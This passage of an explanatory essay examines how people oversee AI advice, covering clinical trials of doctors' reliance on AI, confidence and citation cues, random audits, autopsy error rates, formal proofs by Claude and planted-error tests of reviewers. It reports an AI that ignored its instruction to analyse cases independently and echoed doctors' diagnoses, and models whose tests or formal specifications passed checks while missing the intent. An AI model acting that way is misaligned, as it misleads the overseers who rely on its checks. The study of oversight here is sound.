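Another trial tested whether doctors should see an AI's opinion before or after giving their own, using an AI that usually gave good advice. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American doctors worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. This second group had scored 75% before consulting the AI. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw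 the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. The trial measured the overall benefit and did not separate out the cases in which the AI was wrong.

Everett and colleagues also found that seeing the doctor's answers first can influence the AI. It was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't. Bihorac describes an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges in which the AI listed all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it had not. A doctor who pastes a wrong diagnosis into the prompt may therefore get it back as a second opinion. The AI should receive the case without the doctor's conclusion, as a human second reader does in blind review.

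Recording both judgments separately could still be useful if someone else settled the disagreements. In the trials above, the doctor who disagreed with the AI also decided which judgment was right. In Chanda and colleagues' study, exactly one of the two was right in 219 of the 736 decisions. Sending those to a second doctor would give another chance to catch 48 of the AI's 92 errors, but would require reviewing at least 30% of the decisions. The doctor and the AI were both wrong in the other 44 cases, and those where they chose the same wrong answer would still be missed.

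### Showing the AI's confidence

In the 2020 survey, the AI's confidence was a useful signal, averaging 72% when the AI was right and 35% when it was wrong. The dermatologists paid some attention to it, since they switched more often when the AI was confident. But they still gave up 39% of the right answers that the AI disputed, even though its confidence averaged only 33% in those cases.

The dermatologists paid even less attention to the AI's confidence when the AI agreed with them. On the images that both got wrong, the confidence shown averaged 36%, yet the doctors became surer of their answer. All the dermatologists saw the AI's confidence, so the survey can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

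Overall, the advice made the doctors' confidence a better indicator of whether they were right. The gap in average confidence between their right and wrong answers grew from 6.5 points to 19.5. A hospital that sent low-confidence diagnoses to a second doctor might therefore catch more errors. But when the doctors made the same error as the AI, their confidence averaged 70%, close to the 72% for right answers, so those errors would be hard to catch this way.

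Showing users an AI's confidence score can help even less with its confident errors, because the score will be high. If the model is as overconfident as Apple's, the score would mostly give users another reason to accept wrong answers.

### Asking reviewers how far they trust the AI

Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tested whether doctors make better diagnoses when they have to judge the AI's reliability case by case. Twenty doctors in Japan read 20 patient histories, each with a list of ten possible diagnoses from an AI. Half of the lists contained the correct diagnosis. Ten of the doctors also had to say whether they thought the correct diagnosis was on the list.

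Those doctors got 41.5% of the diagnoses right, compared with 46% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They recognised 87 of 100 good lists but only 36 of 100 bad ones. When they judged the list correctly, they were also more likely to make the right diagnosis, probably because a doctor who knows what the patient has can easily see whether it is on the list.

Participants in the heart-sound trial rated their trust in the AI after every fifth recording. Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03, even though the AI had gone from nearly always right to always wrong. All the participants gave these ratings, so the trial doesn't test whether rating trust helps, but it shows that the ratings were a poor warning that the AI had become unreliable.

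### Explanations and citations

An explanation could expose an error if the reviewer can check it. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when verifying the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem alone. Explanations can also increase over-reliance. The false claim about the muscle test was easy to check, but a subtle misreading of a medical guideline would take much longer to check.

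Good explanations can help people who know less about the task. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) found that marking the relevant area of a chest X-ray raised the accuracy of doctors who weren't radiologists by about 6 percentage points. But all the advice in the experiment was correct, so it didn't test what happens when the marks support a wrong diagnosis.

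Studies in which the AI gave wrong advice have been less encouraging. Bihorac describes a 2023 experiment led by Sarah Jabbour, in which biased AI predictions lowered 457 clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing them which areas of the X-ray the AI had used did little to recover the loss. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading explanations lowered their accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

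Citations had a similar weakness in Chanda and colleagues' study, in which doctors judged whether each source supported the AI's answer before deciding whether to revise their own.

| | No source seemed to support the AI | At least one source did |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: adopted the AI's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Doctor right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

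Trusting the citations was reasonable on average, because the AI was right on 93% of the questions where most raters thought a source supported its answer, and on 66% of the others. But a source can be about the right disease without establishing the answer. When a source seemed to support a wrong answer from the AI, doctors gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

The result is based on few decisions, and the direction of cause and effect is uncertain. The doctors rated the sources after seeing the AI's answer, so some may have found the answer convincing first and then judged the source generously. An experiment that assigned good and bad citations at random would settle this.

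### The clinician in the loop

The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review and approve AI output. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., BMJ, 2026) argues that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who have little time and can't see how the system reached its answer.

Their example is a lump in the thyroid that a doctor considers a harmless cyst but an AI flags as probable cancer. Accepting the advice could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and risking a lawsuit if the AI turns out to be right. As in the labelling experiment, disagreeing takes more work than agreeing.

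A review of 52 clinical studies, cited by Medical Economics, found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone. This is partly because people accept too much advice. People, especially those who are highly trained, also tend to override algorithms they know to be more accurate. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the doctors kept a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 cases where the AI could have corrected it.

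These averages understate the case for keeping a doctor involved. Written questions give the doctor and the AI the same information, but in a clinic the doctor can examine the patient and notice something the AI was never given. Doctors also limit the damage when a system fails badly. In the last block of the heart-sound trial, the AI's advice was wrong for every recording, but the participants still got 58% right.

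Some systems also seem to make few decisions worse. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), doctors made 5,264 diagnoses with AI assistance. They corrected an earlier error in 9.1% of them and lost accuracy in 0.6%. This is good evidence that the assistance helped, but a low rate of harm can mean either that the doctors resisted wrong advice or that the AI rarely gave any.

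Replacing the doctor with another AI would bring back the problem of models making the same mistakes. In Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), Lange argues that AI checking AI means "cross-checking hallucinations rather than catching them", and that oversight must still rest on human judgment. That judgment may weaken if doctors seldom use it. Medical Economics reports that endoscopists who worked with AI have already lost some skill. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that making doctors judge each case before seeing the AI's advice may help preserve their skills, even though it did not make them more accurate in the trial.

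## Finding errors that nobody suspected

If an organisation reviews only the answers that someone doubts, it never learns how many of the others are wrong. Suppose an AI system answers 10,000 questions. Reviewers check the 2,000 answers below a confidence threshold and find 400 errors. The other 8,000 answers might contain 80 errors (1%) or 240 (3%), and the review records would be the same either way. The threshold would also seem to catch every error, since all the recorded errors would fall below it.

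Some confident errors come to light later, as interval cancers do. Many never do, and those that surface may not be typical of the rest.

Published accuracy figures can have the same gap. Anthropic (2026) runs a public dashboard of the software vulnerabilities that Claude has found, and its "true positive rate" covers only the findings that outside security firms have reviewed. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, no human has looked at most of the findings. Unless the firms chose which findings to review at random, the rate may not hold for the rest. Reviewing the findings in order of the model's ratings would not have solved this, because the model gave some findings top ratings they did not deserve.

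### Random audits

The remedy is to check a random sample of the confident answers. If auditors check 530 of the 8,000 and find 12 errors, the estimated error rate is 2.3%. That implies about 180 errors in all, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 95 to 310.

To tell a 1% error rate from a 3% one, auditors can decide in advance how many errors would make them conclude that the rate is 3%. The table shows how often they would then be wrong.

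| Answers checked | Errors needed to conclude 3% | Wrong if the true rate is 1% | Wrong if the true rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 26% | 19% |
| 300 | 6 | 8% | 11% |
| 530 | 10 | 4% | 4% |

The required sample size barely depends on the total number of answers, so an operator with 800,000 confident answers could also check about 530. If the operator passes a system only when a sample of 300 answers contains no errors, even a system with a true error rate of 0.5% will fail 78% of the time.

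An audit corrects only the errors in its sample, 12 out of perhaps 180 here, but its purpose is to show whether the threshold is safe. If the auditors miss a fifth of the errors, they will measure a 3% error rate as 2.4%, and a second AI model that shares the first one's mistakes could miss far more. The audit therefore needs a way to find the truth that doesn't depend on the system or on another reader's opinion, such as the autopsy, which doctors have traditionally used.

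### Certainty before death and findings after it

Podbregar, Voga, Krivec and colleagues (2001), in *Should we confirm our clinical diagnostic certainty by autopsies?*, studied patients who died in an 11-bed intensive care unit in 1998 and 1999. They sorted the diagnoses by how certain they had been before death, then had three specialists compare them with the autopsy results. A meeting abstract from the same study, *Diagnostic accuracy in the medical intensive care unit* (2001), gives percentages that imply these counts:

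| Certainty before death | Patients | Diagnosis confirmed | New diagnosis, same treatment | New diagnosis, different treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 58 | 35 (60%) | 18 (31%) | 5 (9%) |
| Minor doubt | 30 | 12 (40%) | 15 (50%) | 3 (10%) |
| Major doubt | 38 | 13 (34%) | 21 (55%) | 4 (11%) |
| Total | 126 | 60 (48%) | 54 (43%) | 12 (10%) |

The last column matters most because it counts the errors where the right diagnosis would probably have changed the treatment and perhaps saved the patient. These errors were almost as common among diagnoses made with certainty as among very doubtful ones. If the hospital had done autopsies only on the doubtful cases, it would have missed 5 of these 12 errors.

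Podbregar and colleagues report no significant differences between the groups and conclude that certainty could not predict the autopsy findings. That conclusion seems too strong for errors in general. Autopsies revealed something new in 40% of the certain cases and 63% of the others, and a chi-squared test on the counts in the table gives a p-value of about 0.03. Treating doubt as a warning sign gives an AUROC of 0.63 for all errors but only 0.53 for the treatable ones. With just 12 treatable errors, the study could easily have missed a real difference, and the confidence interval for the rate of treatable errors in the certain group runs from about 3% to 19%. The study was also retrospective, so the certainty ratings may not match how sure the doctors felt at the time.

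### Who gets an autopsy

Only 126 of the 270 patients who died had an autopsy, and they were not a random sample. They were younger on average and tended to have shorter stays. Of the 16 patients with a very doubtful diagnosis and no chronic disease, 15 had an autopsy.

If doubtful cases contain more errors, choosing them for autopsy makes errors look more common overall than they are. The choice of cases could also distort the rate among confident diagnoses, in either direction. If doctors requested autopsies on confident cases mainly when a death surprised them, the 9% is too high. If they tended to skip older patients with several diseases, where it is easy to overlook another illness, it may be too low. Even if none of the other 144 patients had a treatable error, the rate across all 270 deaths would still be 4.4%.

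The choice of which deaths to autopsy can greatly affect the estimated error rate. *An elderly woman with ‘heart failure’* (Mull, Reilly and Myers, 2015) cites a systematic review that estimated the rate of major errors at 8.4% for a hospital that autopsies every death and 24.4% for one that autopsies about 5%. This selection problem has probably grown, since the American autopsy rate fell from 19.3% in 1972 to 8.5% in 2007, according to *Agreement between clinical and anatomopathological diagnoses in pediatric intensive care*.

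A hospital can largely avoid this bias by doing autopsies on nearly every patient who dies. The intensive care unit in *Quality control with autopsy on a medical intensive care unit* did them on 93% of the 140 patients who died there in 1995 and 1996. But even a complete set of autopsies leaves out patients who survived. A wrong diagnosis makes death more likely, so errors should be more common among patients who died than among all patients with equally confident diagnoses.

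Reviews of medical records can include survivors too. *Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Adults Who Died or Were Transferred to Intensive Care* (Auerbach and colleagues, 2024) took a random sample of 2,428 such patients from 29 American hospitals. Two clinicians reviewed each record. The reviewers found a diagnostic error in 23% of patients and judged that errors contributed to 6.6% of the deaths. The study sampled patients whether or not anyone had doubted their diagnoses, but a record can't reveal a disease that nobody tested for, and the reviewers knew how each case had ended. The study also did not measure how confident the doctors had been.

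### Tests that ignore the author's confidence

Mull and colleagues describe a case that shows how a routine test can contradict an endorsed error. Emergency doctors diagnosed heart failure in an elderly woman who was short of breath. Two junior doctors later suggested a lung disease, but the senior doctor dismissed the idea. The team had ordered a heart ultrasound on the first day, but it got lost in a queue and reached them only on the fourth. It showed normal heart function. The woman had tuberculosis, and she died about two weeks later. The ultrasound result did not depend on what the senior doctor believed, but it could help only once someone read it.

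Software developers can similarly check a program by running it instead of asking its author whether it works. This check is less reliable when the author also writes the tests, as Cuadron and Gupta's coding agents did, because the tests can contain the same misunderstanding as the code.

With *property-based testing*, developers rely less on hand-picked examples. A developer states a rule that should hold for every input, such as that compressing a file and then decompressing it returns the original, and a program generates many inputs to look for one that breaks the rule. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) built an AI agent that works out such rules from a program's code and documentation, runs the tests and reviews the failures before reporting a bug. The agent can still get the rule wrong, but a counterexample gives a developer a specific input to check.

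Any test covers only the inputs it tries. Suppose a program crashes only when its input begins with one particular sequence of eight bytes. Purely random testing at a million inputs per second would take about 600,000 years, on average, to find it. (Real testing tools use feedback from the program and do much better.)

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

A proof can cover every input at once. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains the method:

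1. The team took existing tests from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that bombards open-source software with generated inputs.
2. They turned each test's expected outcome into a formal statement about the compiled program. For any input under 64 MB, the program must exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.
3. Claude wrote a proof of the statement in the language of Rocq, a proof assistant.
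4. Rocq's kernel, the part that checks proofs, verified that every step followed from the rules of logic and the definitions.

The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds input into a library. They run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), so no person could review them. Nobody needs to, because the checker rejects any invalid proof, however confident the model is. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it therefore doesn't matter if a model makes up nonsense, since the model has to try again when its proof is rejected.

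The work also exposed errors that nobody had suspected. If a program can crash, no one can validly prove that it never does, but trying to write the proof may reveal the fault. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the earlier testing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

A failed proof attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one. Claude could not prove some of the statements, but the programs involved may still be correct, so treating every failure as a bug would raise false alarms.

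### What a proof leaves open

A proof establishes only the stated property, so Keles (2026) suggests in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people stop calling software "verified" and instead name the properties they have proved. A program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit by adding 30 could be proved never to crash and still give the wrong answer for every temperature but one. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers faults like this one, which break an implicit rule about how the software should behave but rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

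The formal statement can also differ from what its author meant. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a test of models that translate mathematics into formal language. The researchers gave a model a deliberately false claim: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, since adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. But the model's translation required x to be a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. In logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable, and a checker would correctly accept the proof.

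Such mistranslations seem to be common. Tolmach and Klaus cite a system whose formal statements compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful to the original mathematics only 60.5% of the time. If both figures refer to all the statements, about 290 in every 1,000 passed the automatic check and meant something else. In another test, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of Etcd, a widely used database. Its answer passed every check but mostly reproduced a textbook version of the algorithm, with little connection to Etcd's actual code. (Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but their examples come from other researchers.)

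A proof also depends on a model of the computer. Claude's proofs assume programs that run one task at a time on RISC-V, a relatively simple processor design. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on other processors and link them to a different version of the standard C library, as Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. Leip's team has since proved a property of a complete program for the more common x86 design, but the proof assumes one specific processor.

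Finally, faults can be in software that the proof doesn't cover. A researcher at kirancodes.me tested a compression program that its developers had proved correct in Lean, another proof assistant. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the result, which was that 105 million runs revealed no memory errors in the program itself but two bugs in code outside the proofs. One was in the runtime, the code that every compiled Lean program relies on.

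Proofs still help against confident errors, because they reduce what people have to check from millions of lines to a much smaller set of statements and assumptions. But if one AI model writes the program, the statement to be proved and the proof, a false belief about what the program should do can enter both the program and the statement, and the proof will still succeed.

It helps to take the statement from an independent source, as Anthropic's team did by using existing tests. Developers can also test a formal description against the actual software it describes. In the same project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it followed a formal description of Python. The team then ran 1.7 million random programs on both it and the standard interpreter. OpenNET reports that the results matched in 99.95% of cases, which leaves about 850 differences, all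 known edge cases.

### Planted errors

Most answers outside code and mathematics have no such checker, so people have to review them. An organisation can test its reviewers by planting errors and counting how many they catch.

Airports routinely test their baggage screeners with fake threats. Dangerous items are rare in luggage, and if a screener misses one, the airport may never find out. *Threat image projection* therefore inserts pictures of fictional weapons and bombs into the X-ray images of real bags. The system records whether the screener reports the item and then reveals that it was a test. The tests also make threats seem less rare, which helps because people tend to miss things they seldom see.

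*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling many results and using a large, representative set of images before judging a screener. A screener who catches 16 of 20 planted items has a hit rate of 80%, but the confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%. For a screener who catches 80 of 100, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%. Scores also depend on the angle of the item and how cluttered the bag is, so the scores of two screeners who see different images may not be comparable.

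The same method could estimate how many real errors reviewers miss in AI output:

real errors ≈ real errors found / share of planted errors caught

Suppose a company plants 50 errors among 1,000 AI answers. The reviewers catch 30 of them, or 60%, and also find 12 real errors. The company then estimates that there are 12 / 0.6 = 20 real errors, of which the reviewers missed 8. This estimate is accurate only if real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. If the reviewers catch only 30% of real errors, there are 40, and they missed 28.

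Researchers have planted errors in AI advice before, as in the Pakistan trial, but regular use would need safeguards. A false diagnosis in a live patient record could cause harm, so a hospital would do better to mix closed cases into the reviewers' work. A company would have to remove planted errors before anyone acted on them. Reviewers who know about the test may also read more carefully than usual. That is useful if the planting continues, but a one-off test would overstate their normal performance.

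The planted errors should also be stated as confidently as the rest of the output and be as hard to spot as real errors. Random audits can supply them by finding mistakes that the system actually made with high confidence.
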